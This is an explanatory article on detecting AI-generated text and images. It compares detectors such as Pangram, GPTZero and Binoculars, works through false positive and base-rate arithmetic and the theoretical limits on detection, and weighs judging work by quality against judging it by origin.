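# Detecting AI-generated text and images, and the case for judging work by quality instead of origin

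## Origin, quality and what a detector's score means

AI content detection is the attempt to determine whether an essay, article or image came from a generative model, a system that produces text or pictures on request. Demand for it grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Teachers, editors and admissions offices now want to know the provenance of the work they receive, meaning where it came from and how it was made, including which people and tools contributed. Many of them use a detector, which is software that scores content for signs of AI generation without any record of how it was made. Detectors make mistakes, people misread their scores, and accused writers have few ways to clear their names. Some readers have therefore proposed judging work by its quality instead of its origin.

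### Two questions

Whether AI made something and whether it is any good are separate questions. Suppose a woman asks a gardening forum why her tomato leaves are turning yellow, and four people reply. A retired grower gives the right cause and remedy, and another member guesses wrong. The other two paste in answers from a chatbot. One is correct, and the other is very well written but recommends a treatment that would kill the plant. Learning which replies came from a chatbot wouldn't tell her which advice to follow.

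In practice readers do not keep the questions separate. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy that forbade the use of AI. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants sent at least one essay that a commercial detector classed as mostly AI-written. On an automated scale that the researchers tuned to match admissions officers' ratings, essay quality had risen since ChatGPT appeared, mainly in grammar, style and clarity. Yet in the 2023 and 2024 cycles each AI-written essay was associated with a chance of admission about 1.5 percentage points lower than that of otherwise similar applicants, and 2.6 points lower once the researchers also held essay quality constant.

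The admissions office ran no detector, so any penalty presumably came from readers' own suspicions. In a side experiment, officers gave lower marks to essays they thought were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for measured quality. Once that suspicion was accounted for, the detector's classification made no measurable difference to the mark. Marking down an essay for breaking the rules is defensible, but these officers lowered marks on suspicion.

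On the merit view, readers should judge a work by its quality, not its origin. Trying to detect AI use, on this view, distracts readers from checking whether the work is accurate, useful or beautiful, and leads to false accusations. On the origin view, who or what made a work is a proper part of judging it. An application essay, a memoir or a painting matters partly because a particular person made it, so readers need to know whether a person did.

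People do move between these positions. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist Freddie deBoer described how a critic ran part of one of his old posts through the detector Pangram and accused him of using AI. One reader commented that the piece had changed their mind. They had meant to withhold time and money from any writer who used AI, but now they expected such a policy to end in witch hunts and would judge text on its merits instead. This argument depends on detectors making mistakes, so it gets weaker as they improve. Other arguments for judging work on its merits don't depend on detector error.

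### The range of AI assistance

People use AI to varying degrees when they write. A person may write every word, ask a model to fix spelling and grammar, write in Portuguese and have a model translate the text, have a model rewrite a draft for style or structure, or type a one-line request and publish the output. In the translation case, the model produces all the English words, but the ideas are still the person's. Pictures have a similar range, from a photograph with a retouched sky to a scene generated from a sentence.

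Even this is too simple, because people and AI can contribute in different orders. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes one writer who accepts an AI outline but writes every sentence, and another who supplies the argument, receives a machine draft and then rebuilds every paragraph. The AI's share of the work can therefore differ across a document's ideas, structure, wording and revision.

Much AI use falls between fully human and fully machine writing. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi et al., 2025) cites an OpenAI study of over a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of writing requests asked the model to modify the user's own text. The paper distinguishes documents with identifiable machine-written paragraphs from those in which a model has reworked a person's sentences throughout. In a reworked document, nobody can assign individual words to one author, because the person's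 ideas and the model's phrasing are mixed throughout the text.

Live co-writing mixes human and AI text even more. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) logged the full writing history of 362 short texts, most of which people wrote together with a model. The texts averaged 459 words and about 23 boundaries between human and AI passages.

Calling any of this "AI-generated" requires a cut-off, and there is no agreed one. Thai and colleagues, several of whom work for Pangram's maker, trained a model that estimates the extent of AI editing on a scale from 0 to 1. For one version, the best cut-off was 0.039 for detecting any AI involvement and 0.960 for detecting text written entirely by AI. For the company's commercial product, Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 3.3*, treat scores up to 0.25 as human, 0.25 to 0.5 as lightly assisted, 0.5 to 0.75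 as moderately assisted, and 0.75 or more as AI. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) uses cut-offs of 0.16 and 0.63 for a related model, though the scales may not match. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) instead classes a book as "substantial AI" when Pangram flags more than 25% of the passages in it.

Dycke and colleagues found that researchers often leave the cut-off unstated. Two widely used test collections label every document as AI, including some in which the team could trace none of the words to a model. The team moved the cut-off between 10% and 50% AI words, a range they consider plausible for real policies, and re-scored one established detection method on the same texts. They used F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how much AI text a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right. The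 method's F1 shifted by at least 0.07 on every collection and by as much as 0.8 on one.

Some researchers have abandoned the two-way label of human or AI. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) sorts text into four classes, according to who created it and who edited it. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2026) estimates a person's share as the information shared by their input and the finished text, divided by all the information in the finished text. These are better descriptions, but an institution still has to decide how much AI help to allow. A language teacher who wants to see a student's grammar and a physics journal that wants readable English have good reasons to set different limits.

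### From a score to a flag

A detector gives each item a score, and whoever runs it chooses a threshold above which the detector flags an item as AI-made. The false positive rate is the share of human-made items that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of AI-made items that it doesn't. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

Better software can reduce both errors at once, but only to a limit. Schnell gives the limit for the simplest case, a pile that is half human and half AI, with no mixed texts. The lowest average error any detector can reach is

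½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of writing lie. It is 0 if people and models produce every possible text with the same probabilities, and 1 if no text that a person might write could ever come from a model. Anywhere short of 1, some error remains however clever the detector. A longer text can supply more evidence and so push the limit down.

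AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random AI-made item above a random human-made one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The admissions officers in the study by Isley and colleagues scored 0.70, measured against a commercial detector's verdicts in place of known origins. A student can't work out from a high AUROC how likely she is to be falsely flagged, because AUROC covers all thresholds and her risk depends on the one in use. For this reason, *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) lists error rates separately for the company's newest detector, which has an AUROC of 0.9916. The detector wrongly flagged 0.0041% of human texts and missed 0.3396% of AI-written ones.

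A detector's measured false positive rate also depends on the texts it is tested on. Binoculars is a detector from the University of Maryland, and its developers reported one false positive in 10,000 human-written texts (0.01%). A Mozilla researcher tested it on a different collection and found about one in 140 (0.7%). Trimming the texts to the best length for Binoculars lowered the rate to 0.4%, still 40 times the rate its developers reported.

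Much of the public's distrust goes back to an early failure. In January 2023 OpenAI released its own detector, with the threshold set high to protect human writers. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that the detector caught only 26% of the AI-written texts in a deliberately hard English test set and still flagged 9% of the human ones. OpenAI withdrew it on July 20, 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy". The failure left a lasting impression because the detector came from the company that made ChatGPT. People still cite it as proof that detection can't work, which is unfair to later detectors.

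### The arithmetic of a flag

The probability that a flagged essay was written by AI depends on both the detector's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of AI-written essays among all those tested.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-made work and wrongly flags 1% of human work. If 100 of 1,000 submissions are AI-made, it flags 90 of them and 9 of the 900 human ones, so 9 of its 99 flags are wrong. If only 20 are AI-made, it flags 18 of them and about 10 of the 980 human ones, so more than a third of its flags are wrong.

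| Base rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | about 10 | 65% |
| 10% | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 50% | 450 | 5 | 99% |

The chance that a flag is right is bc / (bc + (1 − b)f), where b is the base rate, c is the catch rate and f is the false positive rate. Schnell considers a harsher case where the detector catches 95% of AI essays, wrongly flags 5% of human ones, and only 1% of the essays are AI-made. A flag is then right about 16% of the time. With a base rate of 10% and the rates from OpenAI's own hard test, OpenAI's old classifier would have produced 26 right flags and 81 wrong ones per 1,000 texts.

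The instructor doesn't know the base rate. It might be tiny in a supervised class, and the admissions study suggests it can be very high elsewhere. A high base rate makes flags more trustworthy and clean results less so. At 50%, the detector in the table passes 545 submissions, 50 of which are AI-made. Isley and colleagues think their own figure of 56% is probably too low for a similar reason, since companies tune detectors to avoid false positives and accept more misses in exchange.

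### What "100% AI" measures

A score of "100% AI" doesn't necessarily mean that a writer is certainly guilty or that a machine wrote every word, though a writer who finds it next to her name will probably read it in one of those ways. What the score measures also varies from one product to the next.

GPTZero, a large detection company, gives a percentage that represents its model's confidence that the whole document belongs in one of three classes: AI, Mixed or Human. The company says "100% AI" does not mean that AI wrote 100% of the sentences. Turnitin, which sells checking software to schools and universities, gives the percentage of qualifying text that its software judges likely to be AI-generated. Turnitin's *How should I review the AI Writing report?* warns teachers not to treat this percentage as definitive on its own. Turnitin also shows no number between 1% and 19%, to avoid false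 positives. So a 60% from GPTZero might be an uncertain guess about the whole essay, while a 60% from Turnitin might be a fairly firm judgement about three-fifths of it.

Pangram's percentage is also supposed to be a share of the text. DeBoer tested this by adding 71 words by ChatGPT to 239 words from a piece he wrote in 2017. The passage was 23% AI by word count, but Pangram scored it 100% AI with high confidence. Pangram's founder replied under the essay that version 3.3 gives a single label to each segment of roughly 150 to 350 words, so a short passage of mixed text can get one label throughout. He called this "not ideal" and promised changes. Glickenhaus and colleagues report that Pangram 4 is better at separating mixed text. But even a perfect word count would be a poor measure of contribution, because the writer who had her Portuguese essay translated would score 100%, the same as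 someone who had typed only the title.

Judging guilt from a detector's score also requires knowing how common AI use is in the group being tested and what the rules allow. A company that calibrates its percentages on a collection that is half AI-generated can't assume they hold in a class where hardly anyone uses AI. Schnell sets out the steps from score to accusation: the text resembles machine writing, so a machine produced it, so this student used the machine, so she broke the rules. Each step needs its own evidence, and a detector can help only with the first two. A student may have used a grammar tool that her teacher allows, or may have written an essay herself and still had forbidden help.

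### Ways to establish origin

There are three ways to find out where a work came from. The first is to inspect the content, by eye or with a detector. This can be done on any work without anyone's cooperation, but it only lets you infer the origin.

Another approach is to mark content when it is made. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model places in its output, readable by someone who holds the key. Content Credentials are signed metadata that record how someone made or edited a file. Tewari (2025), in *It's starting to look like we'll never come up with a good...*, points out that a watermark turns detection into verification, but only if the company behind the model takes part.

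The last is to document the process, with draft histories, notes, supervised writing or a conversation in which the author explains her choices. Schnell did this for his own paper, recording that GPT-5.6 Pro proposed early structures and generated portions of early drafts, and that he chose the problem, corrected the mathematics and rewrote most sections. No one could have learned this from a detector's score on the finished prose. Such a record still depends on the honesty of whoever keeps it.

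Some schemes combine author declarations with detectors. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, has profiled one such certification body, ProudlyHuman. ProudlyHuman has authors declare that they used no more than minimal AI, then runs their text through several detectors before it grants a label. An honest author whose prose looks machine-made can therefore fail to get a certificate for work she did herself.

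## The view that AI-written text can now be detected well enough

The companies that sell detectors agree that the early ones were bad. Pangram, explaining how its own product works, calls them "abject and public failures" and argues that they measured the wrong thing. Newer detectors learn from examples of human and AI writing. Their defenders say they rarely flag human writers and catch nearly all text pasted straight from a chatbot. A detector can be useful without being right about every document. A magazine swamped with AI-written stories would gain a lot from a tool that caught most of them and almost never flagged a real author.

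### Measuring predictability

A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then choosing one, usually from among the likelier ones. The older detection method uses the same probabilities to examine finished text. The detector feeds a language model the first few words, looks up the probability the model gave to the word that came next, and repeats this to the end. In Pangram's example, "walk" is very likely to follow "I'm going to take my dog for a", and "harbinger" is not.

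The usual summary of these probabilities is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

where n is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to word i after reading the words before it. If every word had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Low perplexity means that the writer kept choosing words the model expected, and the detector takes this as a sign of AI. It needn't know which chatbot wrote the text, because models trained on similar data expect similar words. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), for instance, tests a version that does all its scoring with one small open model, LLaMA-3-8B.

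A strange request can fool this method. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a story about geese who run an accountancy firm. The detector sees the story but not the request, so the geese and their tax returns look improbable, and the perplexity comes out high enough to pass as human. Binoculars, the University of Maryland detector, deals with this by comparing two closely related models, typically Falcon-7B and a version of it trained to follow instructions. It measures how surprising the actual words are, then how surprising one model's predictions are to the other at the same points in the text, and divides:

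score = log(perplexity) / log(cross-perplexity)

When the story turns to geese, both numbers rise and the ratio stays low. Human writing tends to be harder for a model to predict than another model's writing, which raises the ratio.

Both versions mistake plain human prose for AI text. Someone who writes "Thank you for your email. Please find the report attached" has chosen the expected word at almost every step, as a chatbot would, so the words are unsurprising even compared with another model's choices. Much competent writing is like this, including lab reports, cover letters and legal notices. Pangram points out that perplexity detectors also flag the Declaration of Independence and *Frankenstein*, because these texts appeared so often in the models' training data that every word is expected. A cheat can disguise AI text by swapping in rarer synonyms, which raises its perplexity.

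### Training on matched pairs

A trained classifier relies on labelled examples instead of a theory about predictability. Developers show a neural network many human and AI texts and adjust it until its output matches the labels. The choice of examples matters. If the human texts were all restaurant reviews and the AI texts all tax advice, the network would learn to recognise tax advice. Pangram therefore generates an AI text to match each human text in its collection in length, tone and topic, so that the two differ in little except how they are written. The human texts date from 2021 or earlier, before chatbots were common.

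According to Pangram, this gets a classifier to 98% accuracy fairly easily, but the company considers that far too low because one document in 50 would be misclassified. To reduce the errors, it retrains the classifier on them, a technique known as hard negative mining. Pangram runs the classifier over a large store of human texts and picks out the ones it wrongly flags as AI-written. For each of these, it generates an AI counterpart, such as a cover letter for the same job, then adds both texts to the training set and trains again.

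Not every product fits into one category. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says GPTZero relies on perplexity and on burstiness, which is how much perplexity varies through a text. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* describes GPTZero as a neural classifier trained end to end.

### Scoring the degree of editing

Thai and colleagues presented EditLens, their model for estimating the extent of AI editing, at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. To train it, they took human texts from before 2022 and had three models edit them, using a collection of 303 instructions that ranged from fixing mistakes to complete rewrites. They then converted each original and its edited version into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and computed the cosine distance between the two:

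distance = 1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between the embeddings. Identical texts have a distance of 0, and heavier editing increases it. Finally they trained a network to predict this distance from the edited text alone, since a teacher or editor never sees the untouched original.

The distance is a crude measure of how heavily a text was edited, so the team compared it with human judgement. Three people who read AI text every day chose the more heavily edited version in each of 100 pairs. Agreement among the readers and the distance measure was 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

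Thai and colleagues report that EditLens correctly classified 90% of a test set of human, AI-edited and AI-generated texts, compared with 75% for GPTZero, 73% for an older version of Pangram and 49% for Binoculars. The test favored EditLens, because the texts came from the same sources and editing models as its training data. Its F1 score fell modestly on text unlike its training data, from 0.90 to 0.87 on emails and to 0.85 on text from an unfamiliar model.

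A better reason to believe the scores is that they track how much AI contributed to a text. One AI edit raised the score of a human text by 0.38 on average but hardly changed the score of an AI-written text. When human experts revised AI drafts, 89% of the drafts scored lower. The team also ran human texts through nine of the standard commands in Grammarly, a writing assistant. "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest. A teacher who allows proofreading but not rewriting could use a scale like this.

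*MixDetect* (2026) scores AI editing word by word and adds up the scores. The totals rank texts in nearly the same order as EditLens does, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.94, and they hardly change when one person edits another's writing. Such systems detect AI editing partly through vocabulary. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* found that AI-edited text contained "notably" 27 times as often as human text, and "consequently" 21 times as often. None of the paper's 14 stylistic measures captured these words, but a network that takes the raw text as input can use them.

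### Why chatbots keep a recognisable style

Detection need not get harder as models improve. Even a model that could write like anybody usually writes in a much narrower range of styles, and detectors only have to deal with what it usually writes. After a model has learned to continue text of every kind, its makers train it further to be a helpful assistant. This post-training rewards clear and agreeable answers to millions of unrelated requests, and so favours one manner of writing in all of them. Pangram argues that these preferences are then very hard to suppress, and that new models keep much of the style of earlier ones. Getting better at mathematics or programming need not change that style. In terms of the limit on detection given earlier, post-training can keep the total variation distance large even as the model's abilities grow.

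That explanation comes from a vendor, but there is good evidence that the style exists. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies and asked leading chatbots to name the company behind each text. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were right for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This would be impossible if those companies' models had come to write like ordinary people, or even like each other. The two chatbots were right at most 35% of the time for the other eight companies. They usually mistook the Chinese model Kimi K3 for Claude, perhaps because its makers trained it on Claude's output. That confusion hardly matters for detection, since both models are AI.

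### The Chicago test

Pangram cites a test by two University of Chicago economists, Jabarian and Imas (2025), as proof of its accuracy. The Columbia Journalism Review does the same in an article on Pangram's partnership with the newsletter platform Substack. The economists declared no financial interest in the outcome. For the test, reported in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, they gathered 1,992 human passages written before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. They then had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a counterpart to every passage, similar in subject and length.

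Jabarian and Imas ran all of this through Pangram, OriginalityAI, GPTZero and RoBERTa, a free classifier that OpenAI had trained on the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model. For the main comparison, they gave each detector the threshold that best separated human from AI text in each genre. They also passed the AI texts through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text so that detectors score it as human. The ranges below run from the best to the worst result across genres and models, except in the last column, which covers models only.

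| Detector | False positive rate | False negative rate | False negative rate after StealthGPT | False negative rate with false positives capped at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.75% | 0–2.0% | 0–5.0% | 0.1–0.35% |
| OriginalityAI | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | 2.3–20.7% | 0.8–23.0% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7.0% | 25.5–77.3% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 30.6–77.8% | 0.5–51.0% | 15.1–95.0% | over 99% |

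Pangram clearly outperformed the other detectors, and it did worst on short reviews. StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to evade detection, barely affected its results, though a humanizer did defeat it in a 2026 study. RoBERTa performed too poorly to be useful, which suggests that any trained classifier may become unreliable if nobody updates it.

Choosing thresholds on the same passages used for the test overstates every detector's accuracy. When all the detectors used a threshold of 0.5 instead, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on which model wrote them. GPTZero did worse on the human passages, flagging 0.7% of them, but it missed fewer AI passages than Pangram for three of the four models.

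The last column follows a rule that Jabarian and Imas propose for institutions. Scores from different detectors aren't comparable, so an institution should first decide what false positive rate it can tolerate, then set each detector's threshold to stay within that cap, and only then compare how much AI text each one misses. This is a good rule because it makes the institution decide in advance how many honest people it is prepared to flag. With 20,000 human essays, a cap of 0.5% allows up to 100 to be wrongly flagged.

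GPTZero's 100% in that column makes it look worse than it is. Its false positive rate was 0.7% at every threshold tried between 0.1 and 0.9, because it gives nearly all texts a score close to 0 or 1. It could get below 0.7% only by flagging nothing. With false positives capped at 1%, it missed between 0.2% and 2.9% of AI texts.

The sample is also too small to measure very low false positive rates. Jabarian and Imas tried a cap of 0.01%, or one false flag in 10,000, but a single false flag in 1,992 passages, which was Pangram's result, is already 0.05%. Even no false flags in 1,992 passages would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.15%. The test therefore supports "well under 1%" for Pangram on passages of reasonable length, but it can't confirm the 0.0041% that the company reports for its newest version. On restaurant reviews under 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5%.

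In the version that the National Bureau of Economic Research published in September 2025, Jabarian and Imas present the results in a different order but report the same main error rates as in August.

### Readers who can tell

Some people can recognise AI writing without software. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid readers to judge 300 non-fiction articles. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*, and for each of these a model wrote a counterpart from the same headline. The readers judged the articles in five batches of 60. The AI texts came first from GPT-4o, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o with paraphrasing, OpenAI's o1-pro, and o1-pro with instructions to avoid all the signs of AI writing the readers had identified. The readers received no feedback on their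 accuracy.

The researchers began with five readers. Four of them seldom or never used chatbots for writing, and they did no better than guessing, catching 57% of the AI articles and flagging about 52% of the human ones. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. The fifth edited AI text every day and was almost perfect, so the researchers recruited four more people with similar habits. Across 300 articles, the majority vote of these five experts flagged no human articles and missed one AI article, which o1-pro had written.

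Pangram's best setting missed one AI article and flagged four of the 150 human-written ones as AI. GPTZero caught 85% of the AI articles and Binoculars 67%. Binoculars did well on unaltered GPT-4o and Claude text but caught only 2 of the 30 articles written to avoid detection.

A single expert is less reliable than the vote. One of the five caught none of the 30 disguised articles because he or she took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and another flagged 12% of the human articles. An editor who is sure she can always tell may be no more accurate than these two, or than the four people who were guessing. The admissions officers described earlier, with an AUROC of 0.70, performed clearly worse than the expert vote.

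The experts' explanations mentioned vocabulary most often, followed by sentence structure. One reader also noticed the names. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones. These explanations have an advantage over a score because an accused writer can answer them. But they can still mislead. When experts wrongly flagged a human article, it was often because the writer had used a word like "crucial".

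This was university research, and Pangram and GPTZero provided free access to their detectors. Russell and Iyyer have since written papers with Pangram's staff, so their later work isn't independent of the company.

### Tests on models from 2026

Most of the models in these tests are now obsolete, and a detector's record on GPT-4o may not hold for newer models. Epoch AI, which has no stake in any detector, tested the June 2026 versions of three products on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words, all from before 2022, by 99 established authors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. OriginalityAI flagged 19, mostly fiction. Each detector also judged 297 AI passages written from a simple request, such as a short story about a lost dog. Pangram missed none, OriginalityAI missed one and GPTZero missed two.

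Epoch AI then showed the models five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and OriginalityAI 18%. Scientific passages were the hardest to detect, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 written by Gemini. A user who supplies good examples can therefore sometimes get a model to depart from its default style.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026), also by outside researchers, reports a smaller test of Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and a set of new texts from three recent models. Neither detector made a mistake.

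Detectors can miss text from a new model for a while after its release. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports a test of Pangram 3.2 on scientific abstracts shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The detector classified 66% of that model's abstracts as fully human, although nobody had tried to disguise them. It did much better after an update in May, when Pangram (2026) listed improved detection of GPT-5.4 among the changes. The initial result goes against the company's claim that its detector can cope with new models because they sound so much like old ones. The errors were of the less harmful kind, since Pangram classified all 100 human abstracts correctly in that first test.

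The largest recent comparison, by Desai and colleagues, covers 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. One author is from Pangram. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the 9,687 human documents in English and caught 97% of the fully AI-written ones. Surprisingly, Gemini 4 Carbon, a general chatbot given only a written instruction, also caught 97% and flagged just one human document. In early 2025, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer tried the same thing with GPT-4o, which flagged about 7% of human articles when simply asked.

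This helps the case for detection because an institution can now get a second opinion from a system built quite differently, and because the chatbot will quote the passages that led to its verdict. Chatbots can also judge separately who had the ideas and who wrote the words. In a smaller sample, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly credited the ideas to a person in 99% of the human texts that a model had rewritten or polished. This distinction would matter to the writer whose Portuguese essay a model translated.

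The most impressive recent figure for detecting humanized text comes from the detector's vendor, Pangram, which says that its version 4 catches 98.83% of AI text disguised by 13 common humanizers (The Decoder, 2026).

### Estimating the AI share of a large collection

Even someone who would never accuse a writer on a detector's word can use one to estimate how much of a large collection is AI-made. With b as the base rate, c as the catch rate and f as the false positive rate, as before, the share of items that a detector flags is

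q = bc + (1 − b)f

which rearranges to

b = (q − f) / (c − f)

Anyone who knows the detector's two rates for that kind of text can correct for its mistakes without knowing which flags are wrong.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used the detector Pangram to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The University of Maryland led the study, and Pangram's two founders are among its co-authors. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, a total of 9.1%. To check for false positives, the team also ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when almost nobody used a chatbot to write them, and it flagged five (0.1%).

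At that rate, roughly 170 of the 17,059 flagged news articles would be false alarms. That is too many to publish a list of reporters who used AI, but it hardly affects the estimated total. If Pangram caught 98% of the AI articles, the formula gives a true share of 9.2%. If it caught only 90%, the share would be 10%, and if the false positive rate were ten times higher, at 1%, the share would still be above 8%.

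On a sample of 1,000 articles, GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 98.4% of those Pangram labeled human but only 78.4% of those it labeled AI, perhaps because the two treat mixed text differently. If those rates held for the whole collection, GPTZero would flag about 8.6% of it, nearly the same share as Pangram, even though the two would disagree about more than a fifth of the articles Pangram flagged.

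Comparisons between groups need more care, because a detector's errors may differ by group. Pangram flagged 31% of the articles in other languages and 8% of those in English. To test whether machine translation was triggering the detector, the team translated 300 English articles into 12 languages, and the scores fell on average. The other large gaps are harder to attribute to detector error. Newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 had AI text in 1.7% of their articles, compared with 9.3% for smaller ones. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces in the summer of 2025 but only 0.7% of other articles.

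Readers had almost no other way to find this out, because only seven authors had disclosed any use of AI in the 200 flagged articles that Russell and colleagues checked by hand. The team also fact-checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human, and found at least one fabricated or false claim, such as an invented quotation, in 41 of those labelled AI-generated and 5 of those labelled human. An editor who cared only about accuracy would still have good reason to run the detector and check the flagged articles first.

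## The view that text detectors cannot support a verdict on one document

A researcher who knows a detector's error rates can estimate how much of a newspaper is AI-written without knowing which flags are wrong. But a teacher with one flagged essay needs to know whether that flag is wrong, and critics of detection argue that no detector can establish this reliably enough to justify a punishment.

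The blogger Goedecke, in *AI detection tools cannot prove that text is AI-generated*, calls detectors impressive and expects them to improve. But he argues that because language models learn to write from human text, a person could also have written anything a model produces. A high score can therefore make AI authorship very likely, but it can't prove it. Schnell makes the same point with probabilities, arguing that the chance that AI wrote a given essay reaches 100% only if no person could ever have produced that exact text.

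Universities don't need certainty to discipline a student, though, so this argument alone settles little. The more important questions are how much doubt remains and whose writing the detectors misclassify.

### The limit on any detector

Total variation distance (TV), introduced earlier as a measure of how far apart human and AI writing lie, has a simple practical meaning. Suppose a teacher finds a rule that flags 70% of AI essays and 10% of human ones, a gap of 60 percentage points. TV is the largest gap that any rule could achieve, so here it must be at least 0.6. It follows that for every detector

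catch rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues turned this into a limit on AUROC. At each false positive rate, the best possible catch rate is that rate plus TV, or 1 if the sum is greater. Plotting the best catch rate against the false positive rate and taking the area underneath gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible catch rate with 1% false positives |
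|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

The last column matters more to an accused student. Even at the TV that corresponds to a seemingly respectable AUROC of 0.875, no detector that flagged 1% of human essays could catch much more than half of the AI ones. Catching 90% at the same false positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

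The formula doesn't give the actual value of TV. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV shrinks as models get better at imitating people, and they support this with two experiments. In the first, they trained small neural networks on an artificial language with sequences only three symbols long. In the second, they compared human web pages with text from four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model. Because there are too many possible passages to count, they sorted the model's vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups instead of words. In both experiments, larger models came closer to the text they were imitating, but the researchers acknowledge that estimating the true TV between human and AI writing is extremely difficult.

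GPT-2 also never went through the post-training that gives chatbots their recognisable style. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) argues that matching human text is the whole aim of training a language model, so detection can only work until models get close enough. This describes the first stage of training well, but not post-training. Even so, *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (Ponde, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain conditions repeated rewriting moves AI text towards the distribution of human text.

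### Many texts or one

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit is much less severe for anyone with several texts from the same source. Small differences add up over many samples, in the way that a slightly biased coin gives itself away over enough tosses. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to

(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUROC))

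If TV falls from 0.1 to 0.01, a detector needs about a hundred times as many samples to reach the same AUROC. Their example is a suspected Twitter bot, from which an investigator can collect as many posts as she likes. In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

Schnell points out that the two results don't conflict. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens as human and AI writing become more alike, and Chakraborty and colleagues describe how much evidence it takes to detect the remaining difference.

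The reply offers only limited help to a teacher with one essay. Chakraborty and colleagues count sentences as samples, so a long essay supplies more evidence than a paragraph. But their simple formula assumes the samples are independent, and the sentences of one essay share an author, a topic and an assignment. Their more general formula requires more sentences when the sentences depend on one another.

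Collecting the student's other essays might not help either. Unlike a bot account, which uses a model for every post, a student may use one for a single essay in ten. And if her ordinary prose resembles a chatbot's, all ten essays will too, so comparing them with the average human writer's prose would make a false accusation look stronger. She would need a comparison with work she is known to have written herself.

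### Students who write like chatbots

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, builds this problem into the mathematics. The earlier results treat human writing as a single known distribution, but a university marker usually doesn't know how a particular student writes. Suppose a share s of students write so much like a model that the TV between their writing and the model's is at most d. Any detector that catches a share c of AI essays must then have an average false positive rate of at least

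s × (c − d)

In Garland's example, 10% of students are within 0.05 of AI output and the detector catches 80% of AI essays. The false positive rate is therefore at least 7.5%, or about 750 false accusations if 10,000 students each submit one essay. If the university instead wants no student to face more than a 1% risk of false accusation, and the student closest to AI output is at a distance of 0.05, no detector can catch more than 6% of AI essays. Better software can't change this, because the only evidence available to the detector is one text by an unknown writer.

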